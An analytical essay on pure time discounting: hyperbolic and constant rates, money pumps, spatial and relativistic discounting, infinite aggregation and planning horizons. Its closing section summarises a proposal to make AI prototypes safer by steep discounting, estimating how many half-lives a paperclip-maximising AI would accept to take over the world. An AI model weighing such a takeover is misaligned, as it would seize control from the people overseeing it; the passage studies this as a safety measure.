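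He has a separate objection to the threat of exploitation. To profit from the discounter, a trader has to know that she will change her mind, and at what prices. Few of us meet such a trader, so it may be reasonable to assume that we won't. A hyperbolic discounter could also live her whole life without reversing a preference. If one agent weights three long periods 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and another weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.24, they may never get an offer that they would answer differently.

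Richard Pettigrew makes a stronger point, which Podgorski sets out. Suppose we advise an exploitable woman to stop discounting. If the only offer she ever receives is 5 units now in place of 10 in a month, her new preferences will make her refuse it, which is the worse choice by her present weights. No other preferences would serve her better by those weights in every situation she might face. Pettigrew concludes that being exploitable doesn't always make preferences irrational. His argument shows that unexploitable preferences would serve her worse in some situations, but if she keeps her present ones, she still faces a sure loss whenever she meets the trader.

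Callender adds that exponential discounters can disagree with their earlier selves too. Someone with a steep constant discount rate might spend her fortune in one weekend. Like most people, she cares little about pleasures that are over, so on Monday she wishes she had saved the money. The usual answer is that this regret can't change any decision, since every history still open to her on Monday contains the same weekend. Callender thinks the regret can sometimes change her decisions if she dislikes risk. Even so, the case differs from the money pump, in which the agent acts to undo its own plan while the outcome is still open.

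### Rationality at a single time

Hedden gives a more general defence of shifting preferences. He thinks every requirement of rationality applies to a person at a single time, a view called time-slice rationality. If he is right, dynamic consistency isn't a requirement of rationality, and someone who is coherent at each moment has met all the requirements.

Podgorski gives two of Hedden's arguments. The first begins with the common view that whether you are rational depends only on your own perspective, so two people with the same beliefs and desires are equally rational even if one of them is mistaken about the world. Hedden thinks the relevant perspective is your present one. What you wanted last year lies outside it, just as other people's wishes do.

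The other argument concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds a perfect copy somewhere else. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy is you. If rationality required you to keep the same preferences over time, we would have to settle that question before we could say whether a copy that discounts differently had done anything irrational. Hedden thinks we can judge the copy's preferences without knowing whether the copy is you.

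Many people will feel that this leaves something out, because deciding and acting take time. Even Callender says that one wants to count making a plan and sticking to it as a sign of rationality. But Hedden disputes that anything is left out, so appealing to this feeling won't persuade him. A better reply would show that something is wrong with the discounter at a single moment.

Podgorski sketches an argument against hyperbolic discounting that he calls Kantian. Kant thought that if you act on a principle, you are committed to endorsing it for everyone. Similarly, perhaps a person who discounts hyperbolically today is committed today to endorsing that way of discounting for herself at later dates. She would then endorse, at one time, a set of preferences that lets a trader exploit her. The argument doesn't apply to someone who outgrows one ambition and takes up another, because she never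 endorses both at the same time.

As he says, the difficulty is what "endorse" means. It can't mean wanting to have the preference later. A man might care more about today than about tomorrow, but equally about tomorrow and every later day. He ought to want to have stopped discounting altogether a year from now, because he would then be most likely to act as he now prefers. So he doesn't endorse keeping his present pattern, and has reason to prevent it. Nor can "endorse" mean believing that the preference is rational, since someone might believe that on good evidence, such as expert testimony, and be wrong. Until someone finds a third meaning, this argument doesn't refute Hedden's position.

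### Separating time from its effects

The case for a constant discount rate also requires the premise that preferences shouldn't depend on mere position in time. Callender attacks this premise by asking what it could mean for creatures like us.

The proposed test of whether a woman cares about mere position in time is to imagine shifting events along the calendar and see whether her preferences change. If we shift everything, including her birth, illnesses and death, we have only renamed the years, so of course she doesn't care, and nothing of interest follows. If we shift only the rewards, she will be older and closer to death when they arrive, which gives her ordinary reasons to value them differently.

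One could reply that we can imagine a world in which time passes and nobody ages. Callender agrees that such a world is logically possible, but he thinks the laws of nature may rule it out. A person in that world would be so unlike us that it is hard to see why her preferences should be a standard for ours.

He suggests treating time as we already treat space. People pay to live further from rubbish dumps and closer to hiking trails, and researchers explain this by smells, noise, roads and bridges rather than by a personality trait. He expects a realistic account of delay to be just as untidy, with some sensible reasons for discounting and some that aren't.

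The comparison is useful, but it also points to a weakness in the argument. Although a smell can't be separated from the distance it travels, we can usually tell which of the two a householder minds by asking what she would do if the dump closed. Greene's test for impure motives works the same way. We can also check whether a reason is large enough to explain a preference. A healthy adult ages very little in a week, so ageing can't explain why she would demand 10 per cent more to wait that long.

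If Callender is right that all our discounting has ordinary reasons behind it, could those reasons produce a discount rate that falls with delay, and would an agent that followed them reverse its preferences?

### An unknown hazard

Danger can produce a falling discount rate. Callender cites a 1998 paper by P. D. Sozou on hazards of unknown size. Suppose a settler in a strange country cares equally about every year of her life. If her risk of death is a constant λ per year, her chance of surviving for t years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and she will discount exponentially.

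Now suppose she doesn't know λ. She thinks small values more likely than large ones, and her probabilities for λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. To find her chance of surviving for t years, we average over the possible risks:

$$S(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

This is the hyperbolic discount function. The discount rate falls with delay because if she is still alive in fifty years, the country is probably safe, so one more year there would carry little risk.

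She won't reverse her preferences, however. After surviving for s years she has learnt something about λ, since high risks would probably have killed her by then. Updating in the standard way gives her a new exponential distribution with a mean of k/(1 + ks). Her chance of surviving for a further t years is now

$$\frac{S(s+t)}{S(s)}=\frac{1+ks}{1+k(s+t)}.$$

The denominator on the left, S(s), is the same for every future date. Her new weights for those dates are therefore her original weights multiplied by a single number, so her ranking of future outcomes can't change. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this proportionality is necessary and sufficient for consistency.

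With k = 0.1, the settler faces the same choice as the earlier hyperbolic agent, between 10 units in ten years and 10.8 in eleven. Like that agent, she plans to wait. Ten years later, the mean of her distribution has dropped from 0.1 to 0.05. The 10.8 units are now worth 10.29, more than the 10 she could take immediately, so she waits as planned. If she had ignored the evidence of her own survival and reset the mean to 0.1, she would have taken the 10, as that agent did, but her choice would have rested on a mistake about probability rather than a matter of taste.

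In the terms of Halevy's theorem, the settler violates stationarity and time invariance but not consistency. If an experimenter questioned her on only a single day, her answers would look like those of a typical hyperbolic discounter.

Callender thinks this matters for policy. If people face high mortality, scarce food and unsafe housing, a steep hyperbolic rate may be their best response. Some researchers who find that poor people discount steeply have proposed treating the discounting with therapy or drugs. Callender would rather ask why people live in conditions that make such discounting sensible. Irving Fisher wrote in 1930 that poverty may cause impatience as well as result from it.

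The calculation supports him on this point, but it justifies falling discount rates, not shifting preferences. The settler is rational because she keeps to her plans. Someone who reverses her preferences can't justify the reversal by appealing to an unknown hazard.

### Averages that stay the same

The settler's weights are an average of many exponential curves, but not every such average is consistent. Suppose a second settler thinks the yearly risk of death is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. She has the same weights as the government that averaged its two citizens' weights. Both discount the first year at 5.5 per cent and the thirty-first at 1.5 per cent, and at the start both prefer 103 units in thirty-one years to 100 in thirty.

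After thirty years, the settler is about 95 per cent sure that the risk is the lower one. She still discounts the next year at 1.5 per cent and values the 103 units at 101.5, so she waits. The government still has two citizens with equal claims. If it averages their weights afresh, it discounts the next year at 5.5 per cent and values the 103 units at 97.3, so it takes the 100.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if a group's members discount at different constant rates, and the group respects their unanimous preferences and has no dictator, it will be inconsistent. Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal replied that the proof assumes time invariance, which the government violates if it keeps its original weights. But after thirty years it would then be acting as if the patient citizen had 95 per cent of the votes. The settler has evidence for shifting her probabilities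 that far, but the government has no comparable reason to take votes from the impatient citizen, only the wish to be consistent.

### Weaker ties to one's later self

The same mathematics is relevant to Parfit's suggestion that a person may care less about her distant future because she will have less in common with the person she becomes. Over time she loses memories, gives up intentions and changes in character. If these psychological connections are what give her a special reason to care about her future, it seems permissible for her to care less as they weaken.

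Ahmed considers this the best available justification for pure discounting, but argues that it fails. He assumes that each connection has a constant chance of lapsing, so the probability that it survives falls exponentially. He also assumes that some kinds of connection last longer than others. Memories of what one saw on the way to work, for example, fade faster than strong fears or character traits. The proportion of connections that survive is therefore an average of exponential curves with different rates.

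Suppose half of a woman's psychological connections to her future self are memories that lapse at 50 per cent a year and the other half are traits that lapse at 5 per cent. If she discounts by the proportion that survive, her rate is 27.5 per cent for the first year and about 5 per cent for the eleventh. Offered 10 units in ten years or 12 in eleven, she plans to wait for the 12. But in ten years she will have a fresh stock of recent memories, half of which will lapse within a year. Like the government, she starts each year with the same average, so she will again discount the next year at 27.5 per cent, value the 12 units at 8.7, and take the 10. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument can support only a kind of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation, and he considers such discounting irrational for that reason.

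His argument assumes that she discounts in the same way at every date. Podgorski notes that a person needn't do so if her connections weaken faster in some periods than in others. The proof therefore fails in general, but it still applies to the woman in the example, whose connections lapse in the same way every year. She could use the reply that Levi and Hedden gave for Alice. If her later self is partly a different person, then two people have traded themselves into a worse position because of unlucky circumstances, and neither has reasoned badly.

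The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses an example to support the idea that weak connections between a person's present and future selves can justify discounting. In his example, you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more good years, but would erase your memories and transform your character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that accepting it would be rational, and he attributes their doubt to the weak connection between you and the person who would enjoy those years.

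Podgorski answers with a case in which Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. A discount steep enough to justify giving up decades of good life should easily justify moving the pain to the day when Jekyll is barely connected to his present self. Yet it seems clear that he should choose the one-hour operation. Podgorski suggests that people hesitate over McMahan's treatment because it would take away their present projects and loved ones. A person can put her present projects ahead of her later ones and still care as much about later pain as about present pain.

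## What happens when distance is measured from an agent that moves

The preference reversals discussed so far come from the passage of time, which moves every agent in the same direction at almost exactly the same rate. An agent that discounts by distance can also change direction and turn back, so the weight it gives to a place can rise and fall many times. A constant discount rate prevents reversals caused by the passage of time, but not those caused by the agent's movement through space.

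### Three ways to measure the distance to a flood

Suppose a woman who lives in Leeds is visiting Exeter when she learns that a flood will hit Leeds in 2030, a year she will spend in Lima. The flood is no distance from her house, about 370 km from where she is now, and about 10,000 km from where she will be when it happens.

If she measures from her house, her weights are fixed, and she will keep to her plans wherever she goes.

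If she measures from her position at the time of the event, her ranking still never changes, although her weights depend on her travels. Let $a_h(d)$ be her position on date d in history h. She ranks histories by

$$V(h)=\sum_{p}\sum_{d} D\big(|p-a_h(d)|\big)\,v_h(p,d).$$

The agent's travels are part of the history, so each history has a single value wherever she is when she calculates it. The proof that fixed weights never cause a reversal also applies to any fixed function of whole histories, including this one.

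An agent who discounts events by their distance from her may make strange plans, because she can raise the value she assigns to a history by leaving. Suppose she halves the weight of an event for every 10 km of distance, and a flood that poses no danger to her is about to do 100 units of harm to the town she is in. If she stays and fills sandbags, the harm will fall to 60 units, all of which count in full. If she takes a train to a village 10 km away, the flood will do 100 units of harm, but they will count as only 50, so she takes the train. She would prefer a train to somewhere 100 km away, since the harm would then count as about 0.1. Her preferences are consistent over time, so she would make the same choice weeks ahead.

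For some goods, this is still the right way to measure. Someone who moves away from a rubbish dump escapes the smell she minded, even though the dump smells as much as before. So the studies Callender mentions of how far people prefer to live from dumps reveal little about how much those people care about others who still live beside one. The studies also can't show whether they would care more on a day when they drove past. A researcher could test whether concern changes with location by asking the same donors to divide a gift between two towns, once while they were in each town. This would be the spatial counterpart of Halevy's second visit to his students.

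If she measures from her current position a, her utility function needs a subscript again:

$$U_a(h)=\sum_{p}\sum_{d} D(|p-a|)\,v_h(p,d).$$

She now has a different utility function for every place she might stand, and can reverse her preferences by walking. Discounting by delay from the present works in the same way. (Measuring from the agent's position at the time of the event has no useful counterpart for time, because the delay would always be zero.)

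### A traveller who pays on every leg

Suppose towns A and B are 10 km apart, and at the end of the year a charity will pay for a project in one of them. The project in A is worth 10 units and the one in B is worth 15. An agent holds a ticket that determines which town gets the money. The agent halves the weight of a good for every 10 km between the good and the agent's current position.

| Agent's position | Value of A's project | Value of B's project |
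|---|---|---|
| In A | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2.1 km from A, on the road to B | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Halfway | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| In B | 5 | 15 |

The agent prefers A's project while it is in A and B's project while it is in B. Its preference reverses about 2 km out of A.

A trader with a stall in each town can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts in A with a ticket for B's project. The trader charges 1 unit, payable on the spot, to change it to a ticket for A's project. The change is worth 2.5 units to the agent by its present weights, so it pays. It then goes to B, where changing the ticket back is worth 10 units, and pays another unit to do so. When it returns to A, it has the ticket it started with and is 2 units poorer. If it makes 200 round trips before the end of the year, it will pay 400 units in fees over two projects worth 25 units in total.

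The hyperbolic agent in the earlier money pump could lose its two fees only once for each pair of dates, because a future date only gets closer. But an agent that discounts by distance could lose the fees repeatedly on the same pair of places, because it can move closer to a place every morning and away from it every evening.

Foresight stops the fees, as it did for the hyperbolic agent. If the agent knows that its last stop before the deadline will be B, it knows that it will end up with B's ticket whatever it does in A, so it won't pay to change the ticket in A. But foresight also gives it a reason to avoid B. Suppose it is in A with A's ticket. If it stays there until the deadline, A's project goes ahead, which it values at 10. If it makes a last trip to B, it will pay 1 unit there to change the ticket, and by its present weights the result is worth 7.5 − 0.5, or 7. Because its preferences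 would change in B, it will turn down any trip there that is otherwise worth less than 3 units to it.

### Why a constant rate does not help

The agent in this example discounts at a constant rate, since each further 10 km halves the weight. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that when an agent discounts delay at a constant rate, the relative importance of two future rewards stays the same as the agent approaches them. The relative importance of two places also stays the same as the agent moves, but only while both lie ahead of it on a single line.

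Suppose one village is 30 km to the east, another is 40 km to the east, and weight halves with every 10 km of distance. The nearer village then has twice the weight of the other. If the agent walks 20 km east, both weights quadruple, so the ratio is still 2, and it stays at 2 until the agent reaches the first village. After that, the agent moves away from the first village as it approaches the second. The two weights are equal 5 km further on, and when the agent arrives at the second village, that village has twice the weight of the first.

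The ratio can also change before the agent passes either village. If it walks 30 km north from its starting point, the villages are 42.4 km and 50 km away, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.69.

Changing the discount function wouldn't solve the problem. The following proof is this report's own, not taken from a published source. Suppose an agent can travel anywhere, its weights depend only on distance from its current position, and its ranking of goods in different places never changes as it moves. Let P and Q be any two places, a distance x apart.

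1. At the midpoint, P and Q are equally far away, so both have the weight D(x/2). The agent is therefore indifferent between a good at P and an equal good at Q.
2. Since its ranking never changes, it must also be indifferent between them when it is at P.
3. At P the two weights are D(0), which is 1, and D(x). The agent can be indifferent only if D(x) = 1.

If an agent moves freely and measures distance from itself, it can be consistent only if it gives every place a weight of 1, because the distance x could be anything. It therefore can't discount by distance and remain consistent. By contrast, Strotz's theorem allows a consistent agent to discount by delay at any constant rate.

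The midpoint argument applies to space but not to time, because an agent can't affect the past. A traveller halfway between two towns can still send money to either, but an agent in 2035, equally far from 2030 and 2040, can no longer do anything about 2030.

For the same reason, one-way travel isn't enough to make discounting by distance work like discounting by delay. A ship's captain who never turns back can still radio instructions to the port she has left, and as she travels she will care less and less about that port relative to the next one. Discounting at a constant rate would keep her consistent only if she could no longer affect anything behind her.

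An agent that never goes far will see only small changes in its weights with a hyperbola, but it can see large ones with a constant rate. Suppose one city is 500 km to the east, another is 500 km to the west, and the agent moves 10 km east. With the hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.1x), where x is in kilometres, the cities' weights change from 1/51 each to 1/50 and 1/52, so the eastern city has 4 per cent more weight than the western one. If the weight instead halves every 10 km, the eastern city's weight doubles and the western city's halves, so the eastern city has four times as much weight. The ratio would change just as much if the cities were 5,000 km away.

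An agent can keep both a constant rate and a stable ranking in space if it discounts places by how far east they are instead of by their distance. Suppose a place's weight halves for every 10 km further east and doubles for every 10 km further west. When the agent moves east, every weight grows by the same factor, so its ranking stays the same. But a village 100 km to the west counts 1,024 times as much as the agent's own location. The economists' formula, if applied to the past, likewise gives earlier times more weight than the present.

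### Weights on the past

Suppose each further year of delay multiplies an event's weight by 0.95. An event a year ago then has a delay of −1 and a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and an event ten years ago has a weight of about 1.67. Callender credits Hedden with observing that a constant discount rate therefore implies that we care more about the remote past than the recent past, which we don't.

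Critics of discounting have illustrated this with the philosopher Giordano Bruno, whom the Roman Inquisition burned at the stake in 1600. At that rate, his death carried as much weight in 2008 as the deaths of about 1.2 billion people that year. An agent with these weights would let all of them die to save him if it could reach him.

The weight of the year 1600 can't affect a choice as long as nobody can reach the people living then, so economists can say that their formula is only for the future. But that is a fact about the world, and an agent might not be certain of it. If it gave even a tiny probability to building a working time machine, its enormous weights on the past could make the attempt worth almost any sacrifice.

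Some philosophers also think that we can affect the value of past events without causing anything in the past. Lloyd mentions the view that destroying an artist's work after her death can make her life go worse, because it reduces the value of the hours she spent on it. Suppose that is right, and a museum can preserve either a manuscript from 1600 or a painting finished last year. If weights grow with distance into the past, the museum should save the manuscript even if the painter's loss would be a million times greater.

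The weight could instead fall in both directions, so that an event ten years ago counts as much as one ten years ahead. This avoids the absurd weight on 1600, but the agent's wishes will then shift as events go by. Suppose it discounts by a factor of 0.9 a year and compares 10 units in 2030 with 12 units in 2040. In 2026 it prefers the 10, by 6.6 to 2.7. In 2045 it wishes it had arranged to have the 12, by 7.1 to 2.1. The midpoint argument applies to these wishes, since the two dates are equally remote in 2035. So an agent can't discount at all if it weights dates by their remoteness in either direction and its wishes about the past must agree with its earlier plans.

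Most people go further and care little about their own pleasures and pains once they are over. Callender claims that this can change the decisions of someone who dislikes risk, and cites a 2011 paper in which the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that such a person can end up worse off because of her indifference to the past. The following case has the same structure. A hospital has tossed a coin to choose between two treatments for a patient, and hasn't told her the result. The early treatment involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late treatment involves no pain on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. A drug will stop her remembering on Wednesday whether she was in pain on Tuesday.

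On Monday she faces either five hours of pain or three. A doctor offers to change Thursday's session so that it is 29 minutes shorter if she is having the early treatment and 30 minutes longer if she is having the late one. On average this adds half a minute of pain, but it brings the two possibilities much closer together, so she accepts. On Wednesday she cares only about the pain still to come, which will last either 31 minutes or three and a half hours. The doctor now offers to make Thursday's session 29 minutes shorter if she is having the late treatment and 30 minutes longer if she is having the early one. This again brings the two possibilities closer together, so she accepts.

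| Treatment | Original pain | After Monday's offer | After both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 h | 4 h 31 min | 5 h 1 min |
| Late | 3 h | 3 h 30 min | 3 h 1 min |

She has accepted an extra minute of pain, whichever way the coin landed. She doesn't discount the future at all, so no change to her discount rate would have helped. If she had still counted Tuesday's pain on Wednesday, the second offer would have moved the totals further apart, and she would have refused it.

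Even if she knows on Monday that she will accept Wednesday's offer, she still accepts the first one. Refusing it would leave her with either 5 hours 30 minutes of pain or 2 hours 31 minutes, which is a wider gamble than the 5 hours 1 minute or 3 hours 1 minute she gets by accepting. Like Ahmed's Alice, who traded away well-being on two successive days, she does what suits her best at each moment and is worse off overall.

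The patient's sure loss depends as much on her dislike of risk as on her attitude to the past, since she would refuse both offers if she didn't mind risk. But aversion to risk is common, and few people think it irrational to be glad that an operation is over. Her case shows that a constant discount rate for the future doesn't by itself protect an agent from a sure loss.

### Whose clock measures delay

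The length of a delay also depends on whose clock measures it. In special relativity, a clock that leaves the Earth at high speed and returns shows less elapsed time than clocks that stayed on Earth. If a spacecraft travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light and lands after 50 years by the Earth's clocks, its crew have aged only 30 years. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a safe landing has a weight at launch of 0.08 if we count the Earth's years and 0.21 if we count the crew's.

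Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, uses fast travel as an argument against discounting. He imagines astronauts who travel so near the speed of light that they return hardly aged after millions of years on Earth. If we discount by the Earth's clocks, their survival has almost no weight, so it seems we needn't give them enough fuel to land. Cowen expects us to reject this, and asks how the astronauts then differ from anyone else alive in that distant future. He suggests thinking of the universe as a four-dimensional block, in which we discount people's well-being for their position in time no more than for their position in space. (He had posted a draft of the passage a year earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of relativity* (2006), where he also wondered whether interest rates need a "speed" term.)

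A discounter can answer Cowen's question without appealing to dates. The astronauts are alive today, we put them in the spacecraft, and stranding them would be a way of killing them. These reasons to supply the fuel don't apply to people who will be born in a million years. The example is more awkward for a discounter who thinks that dates do matter. If she counts the crew's years, their safe landing keeps a high weight. But a child born beside the landing site on the same day has never travelled with the crew, so their count of years doesn't apply to the child. The discounter must either give equal deaths on the same day very different weights, or count the Earth's years and give both almost no weight.

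Choosing a clock is easier when discounting money. In 1978 the economist Paul Krugman wrote a half-joking paper, which Slashdot's *Paul Krugman's 1978 Theory of Interstellar Trade* introduces, about how to calculate interest on goods that travel at close to the speed of light. A merchant loses the interest her money could have earned in a bank on Earth, so the bank's clock is the relevant one. This solution doesn't work for a pure discounter, because she isn't discounting for lost interest.

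Agents moving relative to each other can also disagree about which of two distant events happens first. Suppose an agent on Earth can secure 10 units at home in ten years, or 10 units on a planet five light years away in twelve. If it discounts by a factor of 0.95 a year, it prefers the good at home, by 6.0 to 5.4. A second agent passes the Earth at that moment, heading towards the planet at 60 per cent of the speed of light. For this agent, the good at home is 12.5 years away and the one on the planet 11.25 years away, so it prefers the planet, by 5.6 to 5.3. The two agents are in the same place and use the same constant rate. If the first agent quickly accelerated to the second one's velocity, its preference would reverse before it had moved far. A trader could then charge it each time it sped up or slowed down.

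Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, finds this sort of dependence absurd. He mainly discusses how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many good and bad events, and several of the best methods depend on when the events happen. He shows that with these methods, two judges moving at different speeds can rank the same two worlds in opposite ways, and adds that theories of pure time discounting have the same problem. He suggests that even someone who thinks moral judgements are relative to a culture will not want them to be relative to the judge's speed.

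He considers replacing ordinary time with a quantity on which all observers agree. The proper time between two events is the time that a clock would record if it travelled from one to the other at a steady speed. If an event is t years and x light years away, with x no greater than t, its proper time is

$$\tau=\sqrt{t^2-x^2}.$$

An event five years from now and four light years away is therefore at a proper time of three years. Wilkinson objects that infinitely many events can lie within any proper time of us, however short, because an event has a proper time close to zero if something would have to travel at nearly the speed of light to reach it. A discounter who uses proper time would give full weight to a good 1,000 light years away in 1,000 years, but almost none to the same good at home in 1,000 years. In a large enough universe, such weights may have no finite total.

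Discounting by proper time also causes reversals, even for an agent that discounts at a constant rate and never leaves home. Suppose it can secure either 11.5 units of a good at home in five years or 10 units at a star four light years away, also in five years. The proper times are five years and three years. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the options are worth 8.9 and 8.6, so the agent plans to take the good at home. A year later, a radio signal can only just reach the star in time, and the proper times are four years and zero. The good at home is now worth 9.4 and the good at the star 10, so the agent switches to the star and sends the signal.

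Lloyd notes the objection that discounting depends on an outdated idea of time, but leaves his answer for later work. That answer could reasonably start from his regions of moral concern, which contain everything a person can still affect, because observers at all speeds agree on the regions' boundaries. But on his view the strength of a duty depends on the number of years between two people's regions, and observers moving at different speeds disagree about that number.

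A discounter who only wants to be consistent can choose one clock, such as the Earth's, and attach her weights to its dates. Her ranking of histories then stays the same however fast she travels, for the same reason that the Leeds woman's ranking stays the same when she measures from her house. She may have no better reason for choosing the Earth's clock than that she lives there. At the speeds people have reached, the choice of clock hardly matters. Six months on the International Space Station put an astronaut's clock only about five thousandths of a second behind those on the ground.

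## Whether small weights keep distant states out of an agent's plans

An agent that uses one clock and a constant discount rate keeps to its plans, but those plans may concern very distant states. A small weight on each distant state doesn't by itself make distant states unimportant, because there may be a great many of them, and the agent may have far more to gain from them than from anything nearby.

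### Adding up the weights

Suppose an agent cares about the stars around it, which are evenly spaced without end in every direction, and gives each star a weight that falls with its distance r. A thin shell at distance r contains a number of stars proportional to r². If the weights fall as 1/r², a shell twice as far away has four times as many stars, each with a quarter of the weight, so every shell adds the same amount and the total weight is infinite. If the weights fall as 1/r³, each shell adds less than the one before, but the stars between 10 and 20 light years away have the same total weight as those between 20 and 40, or between 40 and 80, so the total is still infinite. Weights that fall as a power of distance have a finite total only if that power is greater than 3.

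The hyperbola 1/(1 + kx) falls much too slowly to meet this condition. Exponential weights always meet it, though the nearest stars may still have only a small share of the total weight. If a star's weight halves every 10 light years, the stars within 10 light years have 3 per cent of the total, and the shells that contribute most are about 29 light years away.

(With other kinds of distance, even exponential weights can fall too slowly. If an agent counts distance in links of acquaintance, and each further link brings in 100 times as many people, the weight has to fall by more than a factor of 100 per link.)

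An agent whose weights have an infinite total may be unable to rank its options. If every star has inhabitants who are doing well, every history has infinite value, with or without one more happy planet. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) write in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, if the universe contains infinite value, many theories that don't discount seem to imply that no option is better than any other. Discounting at a constant rate is one way to avoid this problem. An argument by Koopmans also favors discounting. It implies that no ranking can treat all generations equally if it has to cover a wide enough range of endless futures. Hammond and Stern (2020) say Arrow accepted this argument, perhaps reluctantly.

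The agent can still compare two histories that differ at only a few stars by adding up the differences. This method fails if the histories differ at infinitely many stars. Suppose the weights fall as 1/r³, and a plan makes half the stars in every region one unit better and the other half one unit worse. The weighted gains and losses can sum to any number, depending on the order in which the agent adds them, and space has no natural order.

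### How far ahead an agent looks

If the weights on the future have a finite total, the agent has an effective horizon, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a delay long enough to include all but a chosen fraction of the remaining weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, half of the weight lies within 14 years and all but a thousandth within 135. If each year's utility lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first 135 years can change the agent's total by at most a thousandth of the maximum, so it will rarely affect a decision. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that weights that fall faster than exponentially also keep the horizon within a fixed limit.

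Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. He is more interested in attaching weights to dates, with year k given a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from year k onwards add up to 1/k, so half of the remaining weight lies between years k and 2k. An agent with these weights looks about 10 years ahead at age 10 and about 50 at age 50, and it never reverses a preference. Hutter suggests that people also plan about as far ahead as they have already lived. But the far future has much more influence on this agent than on an agent that discounts exponentially. At age 10, it would have to look as far as year 10,000 to take in all but a thousandth of the remaining weight.

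### Growth against discounting

These horizons tell us what an agent will do only if there is a limit to what any one year can be worth. Suppose instead that a foundation can spend its fund only once, and that the good it does is proportional to the size of the fund. If the fund grows at a continuous rate g and the foundation discounts at a continuous rate δ, the value today of spending at time t is proportional to

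$$e^{(g-\delta)t}.$$

The foundation should spend at once if g is below δ, but a later date is always better if g is above δ. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95 a year and a fund that grows by 3 per cent a year, waiting a year multiplies the discounted value by 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.98. If the fund grows by 7 per cent, each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value by about 1.02. There is then no best year to spend, and a foundation that keeps waiting for a better one never spends the money and so does no good.

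The foundation ranks the dates in the same order every year, so it never reverses its preferences, unlike the sliding-horizon agent, which also waited for ever.

An agent that doesn't discount can get into the same position even if no day is worth more than 1 unit to it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which develops a theory of an ideal learning agent, gives the example of a worker who can take l days of holiday after working for √l days in a row. Each day of holiday is worth 1 unit, and each day of work is worth nothing. If she will live for 110 days, she should work for 10 and take the other 100 off. If she will live for 10,100 days, she should work for 100 and take 10,000 off. The longer she will live, the later her holiday should start, and if she lives forever, she never takes it. She would do much better to repeatedly work for two days and take four off.

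Discounting at a constant rate would give the worker a best plan but would still leave the foundation without one. An agent always has a best plan if it has finitely many choices at each step and the most it could gain after a given date, multiplied by its weights, shrinks to zero as that date gets later. The worker's possible gains meet the second condition once she discounts, because a day is never worth more than 1 unit. The foundation's gains don't, because the fund grows faster than the weights fall.

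### Growth limited by the speed of light

A civilisation probably can't grow at a constant rate for ever, because it can't spread faster than light. In Tarsney's (2022) model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, people settle other stars, and the potential value of their civilisation eventually grows as the cube of time, like the volume of the region they have reached. Suppose an agent can collect t³ units once, at a time t of its choosing. With a continuous discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the value today is t³ × e^(−0.05t), which is greatest when t is 3/0.05, or 60 years. The best date is 200 years away at 1.5 per cent and 3,000 years away at Stern's 0.1 per cent.

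| Date of collection | Units collected | Value today at 5 per cent a year | Value today with weights of 1/(1 + 0.1t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | 607 | 500 |
| 60 years | 216,000 | 10,754 | 30,857 |
| 200 years | 8 million | 363 | 380,952 |
| 500 years | 125 million | 0.002 | 2.45 million |

The hyperbolic agent has no best date, whatever the value of k. Anchoring its weights to today's date would stop it from reversing its preferences, but it would still wait forever.

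A constant discount rate, by contrast, eventually outweighs cubic growth in attainable value. In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a civilisation that has spread through the Milky Way 100,000 years from now. At 5 per cent a year, that civilisation's weight is about 10⁻²²²⁷, while cubic growth multiplies the attainable value by only 10¹⁵ between the first year and that date.

The forum post *Rationalists don't care about the future* goes further and claims that such an agent needn't consider leaving the Earth. It supposes that settlers spread from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. Since the galaxy is roughly a flat disc, the utility available each year grows at first as the square of time, while its weight halves every ten years. The post takes this rate from returns on investment, which needn't match anyone's discount rate for utility. It also reports that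 everything after the first ten years makes up 3.3 per cent of the total, but by its own formula the first ten years hold 3.3 per cent and the later years 96.7 per cent. The post is still right that the very distant future adds almost nothing, since everything after the second century contributes only about 0.01 per cent.

It also mentions ways its conclusion could fail, such as a loophole in physics that lets settlers expand exponentially, or discoveries that exponentially increase the utility they get from each star. The agent would then be in the foundation's position, and the influence of distant states on its plans would depend on whether growth was faster than discounting.

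### An AI with a short half-life

In the LessWrong post *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, EulersApprentice suggests using steep discounting to make prototypes of powerful AI systems safer to test. The designers would give the system a half-life of utility so short that long plans have almost no value to it. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips and could make vastly more if it first took over the world. EulersApprentice starts with the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of being left undisturbed, and estimates the gain from a takeover at about 10³⁰. That is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so the AI wouldn't attempt a takeover that needed more than 100 half-lives. If the half-life is one second, this rules out any takeover that takes longer than 100 seconds.

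The estimate is rough, but doubling the gain adds only one half-life to the wait it would justify. Even a gain of 10⁶⁰ would justify a wait of only about 200 half-lives.

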